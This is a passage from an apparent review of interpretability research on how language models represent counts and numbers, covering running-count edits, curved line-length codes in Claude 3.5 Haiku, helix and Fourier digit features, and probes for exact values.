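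| A's state with B's count reading | $h_A + ((h_B - h_A)\cdot d)\,d$ | never |

Replacing the whole state was bound to transfer the answer, because the trials compared only the answer's first token, which depends only on this state. Giving B's state A's count reading changes little, since the probe's direction accounts for only 3 to 9% of the squared distance between two count states. The bottom row shows that the direction that encodes the count does not control the answer at the last layer. In five of the six models, Dai and Fan transferred the answer using only the directions with which the model scores possible answer tokens. This also worked when the model copied a number or looked one up, so the model uses these directions to output numbers in general, not just counts.

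Failed pushes along the direction at earlier layers are weaker evidence against it, because replacing the whole state often failed there too. Full replacement transferred at least 80% of answers only from layer 19 of 24 onward in gpt-oss-20b, and from layer 49 of 52 onward in Muse Glimmer 30B. Before those layers, attention can still bring the count from the items to the final token, which undoes the edit.

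### Edits at the counted items

Dai and Fan therefore also edited the hidden states of the items themselves. At item 20, for example, they replaced the part of the state that varies with the count with the corresponding part from item 24, and shifted the following items by four as well. The edited subspace had 8 or 16 dimensions in the three models that responded. The table gives the average change in the answer per position of shift, so a model whose answer changed by the full shift would score 1.

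| Model and layer | Shift at the items | Random direction at the items | Same shift at the final token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 11 of 24 | 0.43 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 17 of 24 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| gpt-oss-120b, layer 17 of 36 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 26B, layer 14 of 30 | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.00 |

In the other three models, no tested layer scored above 0.08. These models may read the count at layers between the four tested, or in a way the edit doesn't affect.

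Position matters, because the same edit at the final token had little or no effect (last column). It is less clear how much the extra dimensions matter at the items, because Dai and Fan don't report shifting the item states along the probe's single direction. One random direction is also a weak control, since the subspace holds 64 to 99.9% of the variation between item states.

Another experiment tested how the count passes from one item to the next. Dai and Fan copied the hidden states of the last 8 or 12 items from one sequence into another of a different length, then added more items. For example, if the states come from a 30-item sequence and are copied into a 20-item one, and five items are then added, a model that recounts the items in the text should answer 25, while one that continues from the copied states should answer 35. The answer exactly matched the count continued from the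 copied states in 10 of 13 tests with gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 with Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 with gpt-oss-120b. Writing a model's own states back changed nothing.

In gpt-oss-20b, each edit worked at different layers:

| Edit | Layers where it worked |
|---|---|
| Copy the last eight items' states, from a starting layer upward | starting at layers 2 to 8 |
| Shift the count subspace at the items | 11 and 17, of four tested |
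| Replace the whole state at the final token | 19 and later |
| Push the final token along the probe's direction | none |

These results suggest that the model carries the running count from item to item in its early layers, reads it from the items in its middle layers, and turns it into an answer at the final token in its late layers. An edit at the items can come too late, as with names, or so early that the model overwrites it by recomputing the count from the tokens.

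In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) found that the count is similarly carried from one item to the next in much shorter lists. When they copied the states of the last few items in one list onto the first few items of another, the next item in the second list encoded the first list's total plus one. They also read the running count at a single item by copying its state into a prompt with only one placeholder item and asking the model for the count. Qwen2.5 7B gave the right position with a probability of at least 0.84 for every position up to nine when the items were identical, but the probability fell to 0.26 at the sixth position when they were different.

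In gpt-oss-20b, by contrast, copying one, two or four items did not carry the count forward. This need not conflict with the result from Hasani and colleagues. A single state may contain enough information to answer a question about a short list, but not enough for later items to continue a long count.

In a row of identical items, the running count rises in step with the position in the text, so editing the count may also edit the position. When Dai and Fan mixed the counted item with others, they could use probes to decode the count and the total length along nearly perpendicular directions. They did not shift these directions separately, so the item-position experiment doesn't show which of the two the models used.

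### Line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A character count is less closely tied to token position, because tokens differ in length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines. The model is closed, but the researchers work at Anthropic, which built it. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to compute how many characters the current line already has, how many the width allows, and whether the next word fits.

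A linear probe predicted the number of characters so far with an $R^2$ of 0.985 after an early layer. That looks like a straight number line, but it isn't one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages lay along a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. If the counts were evenly spaced around half a circle, a linear probe would still reach

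$$R^2 = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986$$

and would misjudge the two ends of a range from 0 to 150 by only about 14 characters.

The model's resolution along the curve falls as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges widen for longer lines. People also perceive large numbers more coarsely, but the widening is not evidence for an exact logarithm, because small errors in adding up token lengths would accumulate along a line and could also widen the ranges. Probes that classified the count had a typical error of 5 characters.

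To test whether the model uses the curve, they removed the subspace that contains it from one early layer. Predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count in a particular text, with lines of up to 50 characters, which stopped after 42 characters, just before the word "aluminum". The word doesn't fit, so the model should break the line. They replaced the average state for the true count with the average for another count $c$:

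$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

This substitution, applied to the last two tokens in three early layers, changed whether the model broke the line, even when it was restricted to the six dimensions. The substitution was tested on only this example, whereas the removal was tested on many texts.

Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the count by editing the prompt instead of the hidden states. Some of the attention heads that count from the last line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum text, with the line length unchanged, drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. This is good evidence for the mechanism because they chose "@@" after seeing what the heads attend to.

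### Why a curve can be more useful than a line

An attention head compares two hidden states by an inner product, after applying a linear map to each. As with steering toward a particular year, a curve lets the inner product peak where two values match, which a straight line does not. The head can also move the peak. If the current count $i$ and the line width $k$ lie on a circle, at angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_k$, it can rotate one of them by a small angle $\delta$ and compute

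$$\cos(\theta_i + \delta - \theta_k)$$

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Claude that respond most strongly when the line width is slightly greater than the character count, which is when the line is about to end. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads that rotate the count's representation by different amounts.

A curve in six dimensions also lets the model keep neighbouring counts distinguishable with vectors of similar length. On a single line, it would need either very long vectors or very small steps to keep 150 counts apart.

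The final decision about whether the next word fits is simpler. Late in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't, much as in Qwen's comparison of two numbers. So the same model uses a strongly curved code to align two counts and a flatter one just to find which is larger.

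Gurnee and colleagues started with one-dimensional linear probes and made little progress. They later compared the six-dimensional substitution with replacing the whole average state, but not with a push along a single direction. The experiment therefore shows that the curve's subspace is enough to change the decision, but not that such a push would have failed.

Dai and Fan tested straight paths between two counts at the final token's last layer. As they moved the state from one count to the other, the answer switched about halfway. Of the 79 pairs with other possible answers in between, at most seven had a point on the path where one of those answers became the most probable. Steering ages along a straight line produced similar jumps. In the count experiment, the jumps may reflect the output channel, in which the state already favours a particular token and no longer has to encode size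 smoothly.

### Readings beyond the counting limit

To study what happens when models lose count, Dai and Fan fitted probes to sequences within each model's counting limit and applied them to sequences up to 20% longer. Within the limit, the probe's reading rises by one for each added item. Beyond it, the reading at the earliest tested layer still rose, by 0.32 to 0.51 per item in five models and by 0.06 in gpt-oss-20b. At the last layer, it fell in all six models, by 0.33 to 1.69 per item. Shifting the count at the items also stopped working beyond the limit, with changes of at most 0.10 per item.

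Dai and Fan call this a collapse, in which the early layers keep a weakened signal of size but the later layers no longer turn it into an exact answer. However, a probe fitted to part of a curve would show a similar pattern even without a collapse. In a toy example, counts are evenly spaced around a circle and continue at the same pace beyond the limit.

| Arc covered up to the limit | Probe's R² within the limit | Change in reading per item beyond it |
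|---|---|---|
| 120° | 0.998 | 0.34 |
| 180° | 0.986 | −0.39 |
| 240° | 0.946 | −1.19 |

A slight bend in the early layers and a stronger one at the end would reproduce most of the measured slopes, though not the steepest falls. The models do lose count, but the falling probe reading doesn't show why. A probe trained on longer sequences could test whether the last layer still separates these counts.

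### Correct readings and wrong answers

If a model encodes the right count but gives the wrong answer, removing the interference should correct the answer. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tried this on lists of repeated words. Llama 3.2 1B counted ten copies of "apple" as 8, although a linear probe recovered the count with an $R^2$ above 0.99 from the first layer on. The probe used only 13 prompts, and here too the count rises with the length of the text.

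Venkatesh traced the model's wrong answer of 8 for longer lists to the feed-forward block in layer 14 and set that block's output to zero. The model still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words, and its answer for 12 and 15 words changed from 8 to 16. In the 3-billion-parameter model, replacing a late block's output with its average from lists of different words worked better. For lists of 10, 11 and 12 words, the model's answers changed from 14 each time to 11, 11 and 13. This improvement suggests that the model still had a usable count when it answered wrongly.

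Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tested seven larger models on lists of 3 to 15 words. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true count 85 to 96% of the time. Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 27B both often gave an even number for a list of odd length. Multiplying the output of a late feed-forward block by −0.5 corrected 20% of these errors in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 25% in the 14-billion-parameter one, but only 5.5% in Gemma.

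When applied to all lists, the change also broke 182 of Qwen's correct answers while fixing 84 wrong ones. Steering with average hidden states fixed 28 to 43% of the errors on odd-length lists in the three models, but on lists that Gemma had counted correctly, it cut accuracy from 100% to 35%. An edit that let the model use its stored count should not spoil correct answers, so these edits probably just made odd answers more likely.

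## How magnitude and periodic digit features share one number token

A hidden state can place 347 near 350 on a smooth scale of size and encode its last digit, 7, in other dimensions. Researchers have found such digit codes in most of the models they examined. The codes are periodic features, which repeat at a fixed interval as the numbers grow.

### A size estimate and a last digit

Suppose one feature gives a size estimate of 344 with an error of less than 5, so the number is one of the nine from 340 to 348. Suppose another feature gives the last digit as 7, which by itself leaves a hundred candidates between 0 and 999. The only number that fits both is 347.

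In general, if the size estimate is $\hat{s}$ and the last digit is $r$, the number is

$$n = r + 10 \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{\hat{s} - r}{10}\right)$$

The estimate only has to be accurate to within 5, half the interval at which last digits repeat. If the error is larger, the formula gives a wrong number with the right last digit. For example, if the correct answer is 347 and the estimate is 341, the formula gives 337, which is wrong by exactly 10.

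Real models often make mistakes like this. When Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found the same in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on sums of two numbers. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were too low by 10 and 28% were too high by 10. This pattern fits a model that gets the last digit right and the size slightly wrong, but a model that handled each digit separately could also produce it.

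### The helix model

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) describes periodic components in GPT-2 XL's vectors for number tokens. Models trained from scratch on addition were less accurate than pretrained ones, but matched their accuracy when given the pretrained number vectors.

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for both periodic and smooth structure in GPT-J. They took its hidden states for the numbers 0 to 360 after the first layer and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different periods. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component also rose in nearly a straight line. They combined these findings in one formula for the hidden state of a number $a$, apart from a constant:

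$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

$B(a)$ is a list of nine values, and $C$ is a matrix with nine columns, each a direction in activation space. A regression fits $C$ to the real hidden states. The term $a$ moves the state along a straight line, and each cosine and sine pair moves it around a circle once every $T$ numbers. The pair with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, the pairs with periods 5 and 10 encode the last digit, and the pair with period 100 encodes the last two digits.

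A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase. On a helix with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 lie directly above one another. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the full model, which has one line and four circles, a generalized helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's hidden state with the helix formula's approximation of the state for the right number. The table shows how much this raised the model's score for the right answer at the best layer for each task. "Waves only" is the same formula refitted without the linear term, and the polynomial uses the powers $a$ to $a^9$.

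| Task | Real hidden state | Helix | Waves only | Polynomial | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 4.77 |

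For addition, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the real hidden state. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers did not have this effect. When the helix was fitted to only 80% of the numbers, it still worked on the rest. Removing the helix's directions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole hidden state. Fits to Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B also worked well for addition. But on three of the other tasks, the helix did worse than nine principal components, so the hidden states must contain useful structure that the helix leaves out.

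A polynomial of degree nine can't alternate between odd and even across a hundred numbers, yet it scored 0.88 on the odd-even task, compared with 0.98 for the real hidden state. A rise in the right answer's score therefore doesn't always mean that the model received the information the task requires.

### What the linear term adds

Dropping the linear term lowered the score for addition from 7.21 to 6.83, a loss of about 5% of the real state's effect. This drop understates the role of size, because the circle with period 100 also encodes size by giving each number from 0 to 99 its own angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the direction for the linear term overlaps with the one for the period-100 sine, so the refitted waves can partly replace the linear term.

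The polynomial gives another estimate because it can follow any gentle curve but cannot repeat every ten numbers, so it preserves size and loses the last digit. It had 37% of the real state's effect on addition. When GPT-J had to divide by 5 and round down, which depends mostly on size, the polynomial did as well as the helix.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the line alone is enough for addition. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an $R^2$ of 0.997, added the positions of two numbers, and took the number nearest the result as the answer. For sums below 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. The low score is unsurprising, because over the range from 0 to 99 an $R^2$ of 0.997 still means a typical error of 1.6. Each sum combines three such errors, and a rough calculation gives 14% correct answers. If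 the last digit were already known, the same line would usually be accurate enough to choose between 37 and 47.

### When a slow wave looks like a line

The "linear" and "periodic" parts of a representation can be hard to tell apart, because the rising part of a slow wave is almost straight over a short range. The table shows how well a straight line fits a sine wave with a period of 400, for ranges centred on a point where the wave rises through zero.

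| Range of numbers | Part of the wave | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | one-tenth | 0.99998 |
| 100 | one-quarter | 0.999 |
| 200 | half | 0.986 |
| 400 | all | 0.61 |
| 800 | two full waves | 0.15 |

With only a hundred numbers, nobody could distinguish this wave from a line in real data. The choice of periods also affects how much the linear term contributes, even when the hidden states are the same. Kantamneni and Tegmark's slowest wave completes a full cycle between 0 and 99. If they had chosen a period of 400 instead, the waves could have reproduced the line almost perfectly, and dropping the linear term would have made almost no difference. If they had used only periods 2, 5 and 10, the line would have carried nearly all the information about the tens digit.

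The range of numbers analysed can also hide a periodic feature. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the peak at period 2 when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361, because a Fourier transform of an odd number of points has no wave with a period of exactly 2. They therefore rely on later evidence for this feature, including neurons in GPT-J that respond differently to odd and even numbers.

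A longer range of numbers should help distinguish a line from a wave, since the wave eventually turns back. In GPT-J, though, the first principal component jumps at 100, where numerals gain a third digit. Extending the range past 99 therefore adds this jump as well as showing more of the curve.

The helix formula also assumes an evenly spaced size scale. If its directions are at right angles, the distance $d$ between two numbers that differ by $\delta$ is given by

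$$d^2 = s^2\delta^2 + 4\sum_T r_T^2 \sin^2\frac{\pi\delta}{T}$$

where $s$ is the length of one step along the line and $r_T$ is the radius of each circle. Only the difference between the numbers matters, so 2 and 9 should be as far apart as 92 and 99. This conflicts with Cacioli's finding that distances in Llama 3 8B shrink as numbers grow. Replacing $a$ with a compressed function such as $\log a$ could reconcile the results without changing the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not compare such a version with theirs, and the two studies used different ranges of numbers.

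### Decoding exact numbers with sine waves

Linear probes had rarely recovered exact numbers, and Kadlčík and colleagues suspected that the probes had the wrong form. They studied the vectors that enter the first layer for the numbers 0 to 999 in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. Their probe gives every integer $n$ a score and chooses the highest:

$$\text{score}(n) = (W_{\text{in}}x) \cdot (W_{\text{out}}s_n)$$

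Here $x$ is the vector to decode, $s_n$ is a fixed list of sines and cosines evaluated at $n$, and the two matrices are learned in training. Because $s_n$ is defined for every integer, the probe can recognize numbers absent from its training data. Kadlčík and colleagues tested it only on such numbers, with all thousand numbers as possible answers.

The probe was almost always right in nearly every model. It beat probes for raw values and logarithms, and one based on binary digits. Shuffling the vectors or replacing them with random ones reduced its accuracy to zero.

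The sinusoidal probe's results are compatible with the finding that models encode numbers linearly, although Kadlčík and colleagues say the two conflict. A linear probe with a typical error of 5 on these numbers would have an $R^2$ of 0.9997, yet its predictions would round to the right integer only about 8% of the time. The sinusoidal probe could also use slow waves, which can track magnitude much as a line does.

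Unlike the other models' number vectors, those of OLMo 2 32B showed little of the wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so it must either have precise information about the numbers in a form the probe can't detect or build a suitable representation in later layers.

Štefánik and colleagues extended the method to hidden states in ordinary sentences, using a probe that learns the periods of its waves. Across six models, the probe recovered unseen numbers with more than 90% accuracy in most tests. Most of the weak results were at the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others too. The exact value can thus still be recovered from the middle layers, where other researchers find smooth scales of size.

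Kadlčík and colleagues also asked whether poorly represented numbers cause arithmetic errors. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe failed on only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The number 4 was the only one of these that could occur in their addition problems. It appeared in about 0.4% of the problems, but those problems accounted for 4.6% of the errors. In subtraction, by contrast, numbers the probe misread occurred in about 0.6% of problems and 0.4% of errors.

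They then adjusted the four vectors until the probe decoded them correctly. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. The adjustment changed each vector as a whole, so it may have improved the size information as well as the digit information.

### A separate circle for each digit

Levy and Geva's probes read each digit from its own circle. For a digit $t$, the probe predicts the point

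$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

On held-out numbers up to 2,000, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In bases other than 10, they usually scored below 20%. A probe that used a single circle for the whole value got the exact number less than 1% of the time, but this test is very strict because neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart.

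These circles differ slightly from those in the helix. On the helix's circle with period 100, 47 lies between 40 and 50, whereas on a circle for the tens digit, 47 and 40 are at the same point.

To test whether Llama 3 uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it problems such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. An intervention on a linear direction succeeded less than 1% of the time.

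The digit circles therefore influence the answer but don't fully control it. This may be because the edit leaves the size scale unchanged, so the hidden state still encodes a number near 375 even though its tens digit is now 2. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the number or may have already passed on some information before the edit at layer 3.

Results from a comparison task also suggest that Llama represents digits separately. When two numbers differed in only one digit, Llama chose the larger one 94% of the time if they differed in the units and 92% if they differed in the hundreds. If it were comparing noisy estimates of size, it should have been much less accurate when only the units differed.

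### Which models learn readable digits

A linear probe may be unable to read the last digit even when the Fourier spectrum has a peak. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined that had been trained on ordinary text, from GloVe to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. The peaks also appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because round numbers are common.

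They explain the difference with an artificial code that places each number on a line. The position depends on the last digit $r$ and on $m$, the number without its last digit:

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm$$

If $A$ is large enough compared with $B$, all numbers ending in 7 lie close together, and a linear classifier can recognize them. If $B$ is more than nine times $A$, the numbers lie along a line in order of size, and their last digits cycle repeatedly from 0 to 9. A linear classifier with ten classes can cut this line into at most ten stretches, so Fu and colleagues prove that its accuracy on the numbers 0 to 999 is at most 10.9%, barely above chance.

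An ordinary number line is the special case $A = 1$ and $B = 10$, where $e(n) = n$. A linear classifier therefore can't read the last digit from a size scale, even a perfectly precise one. A model needs additional structure to make the digit linearly readable.

With many dimensions, the best direction $v$ for reading the digit has the highest ratio

$$\frac{v^\top S_B v}{v^\top S_W v}$$

where $S_B$ measures the variation between the average vectors for the ten last digits, and $S_W$ measures the variation among numbers that share a last digit. Size contributes to $S_W$, since 7 and 997 have the same last digit but very different sizes. If size varies along the same directions as the digit, it can hide the digit. If it varies at right angles to them, it does no harm, however large the variation.

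Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and tested how well a linear classifier could predict the last digit from the models' number vectors. In the table, a score of 0 means chance accuracy and 100 means perfect accuracy. Muon and AdamW are methods for updating a model's weights during training. An LSTM is an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, and Mamba-2 is a newer one.

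| Model or change to its training | Last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer, trained with Muon | 85.4 |
| Transformer, trained with AdamW | 72.1 |
| Mamba-2, trained with AdamW | 80.1 |
| LSTM | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 39 |
| word2vec | 29.3 |
| Transformer (Muon), each number isolated from other numbers | 45.0 |
| Transformer (Muon), context of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Transformer (Muon), numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
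| Transformer (Muon), numbers replaced at random | about 0 |

The periodic peaks remained after every change to the training text. Replacing numbers at random preserved their overall frequencies, which were enough to produce the peaks but not to make the digits readable. A transformer apparently learns readable digits from the surrounding words and nearby numbers. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but variation among numbers with the same last digit hid the signal. Adding residual connections, which give the LSTM a residual stream, partly solved the problem.

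In eight existing models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, the classifier scored at least 99.4 on the last digit. It scored near chance on remainders after division by 7, except in DeepSeek-V3, where it scored 84.4. The base also affects which remainders are readable. A model trained on addition in base 15 developed readable remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

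A successful classifier doesn't show that a model uses readable digits, although Fu and colleagues describe them as functional. They fine-tuned two of their transformers on long additions, and the one trained on normal text learned faster than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. Readable digits may not be the reason, because the random replacement also removed everything else the model could have learned about numbers from text.

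### Small variance and exact values

Cacioli found that logarithmic size explains much more of the distances between hidden states than digit count does. The hidden states could still encode digits exactly, because a feature can separate neighbouring numbers well while adding little to the overall variance.

Suppose a hidden state places the numbers 0 to 999 evenly along a line and their last digits on a circle of radius $r$. The line accounts for 99% of the variance and the circle for 1%. Neighbouring numbers are $0.035r$ apart on the line but $0.62r$ apart on the circle. The table shows how often one could recover the exact number if every coordinate had random noise with a standard deviation of $0.05r$.

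| Information used | Share of variance | Exact number recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Line only | 99% | 27% |
| Circle only | 1% | 1% |
| Line and circle | 100% | 99.9% |

Most of the variance along the magnitude line comes from numbers that are far apart, such as 50 and 900, which are easy to distinguish anyway. The periodic digit circle adds almost nothing to the distances between such numbers, but it encodes the last digit.

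GPT-J shows a similar mismatch between variance and use. The helix did better on addition than nine principal components, even though those components capture at least as much variance as any other nine-dimensional fit. The helix's faster waves, which separate neighbouring numbers, were also generally smaller than its slower ones. A small share of variance isn't a sign of importance either. In Dai and Fan's experiments, the direction that encoded a count had a small share but did not control the answer.

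Cacioli planned to test for periodic patterns only if the smooth scales fitted poorly, with an $R^2$ below 0.20 at most of the layers he focused on. The lowest value he reports is 0.68, so he never ran the test. He writes that he found no evidence of remaining periodic structure, but he had not tested for it. In the example above, a smooth scale would explain nearly all the variation in distances, so he would have skipped the test under the same rule even though the last digit was perfectly readable.

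His test numbers would also have made a periodic code hard to find. Of the 26 numbers, 16 end in 0, one is 15, and the other nine are the single digits 1 to 9, whose last digit is the number itself. A better test would use consecutive numbers such as 341 to 379, whose last digits go through several cycles while their size changes by only about 11%.
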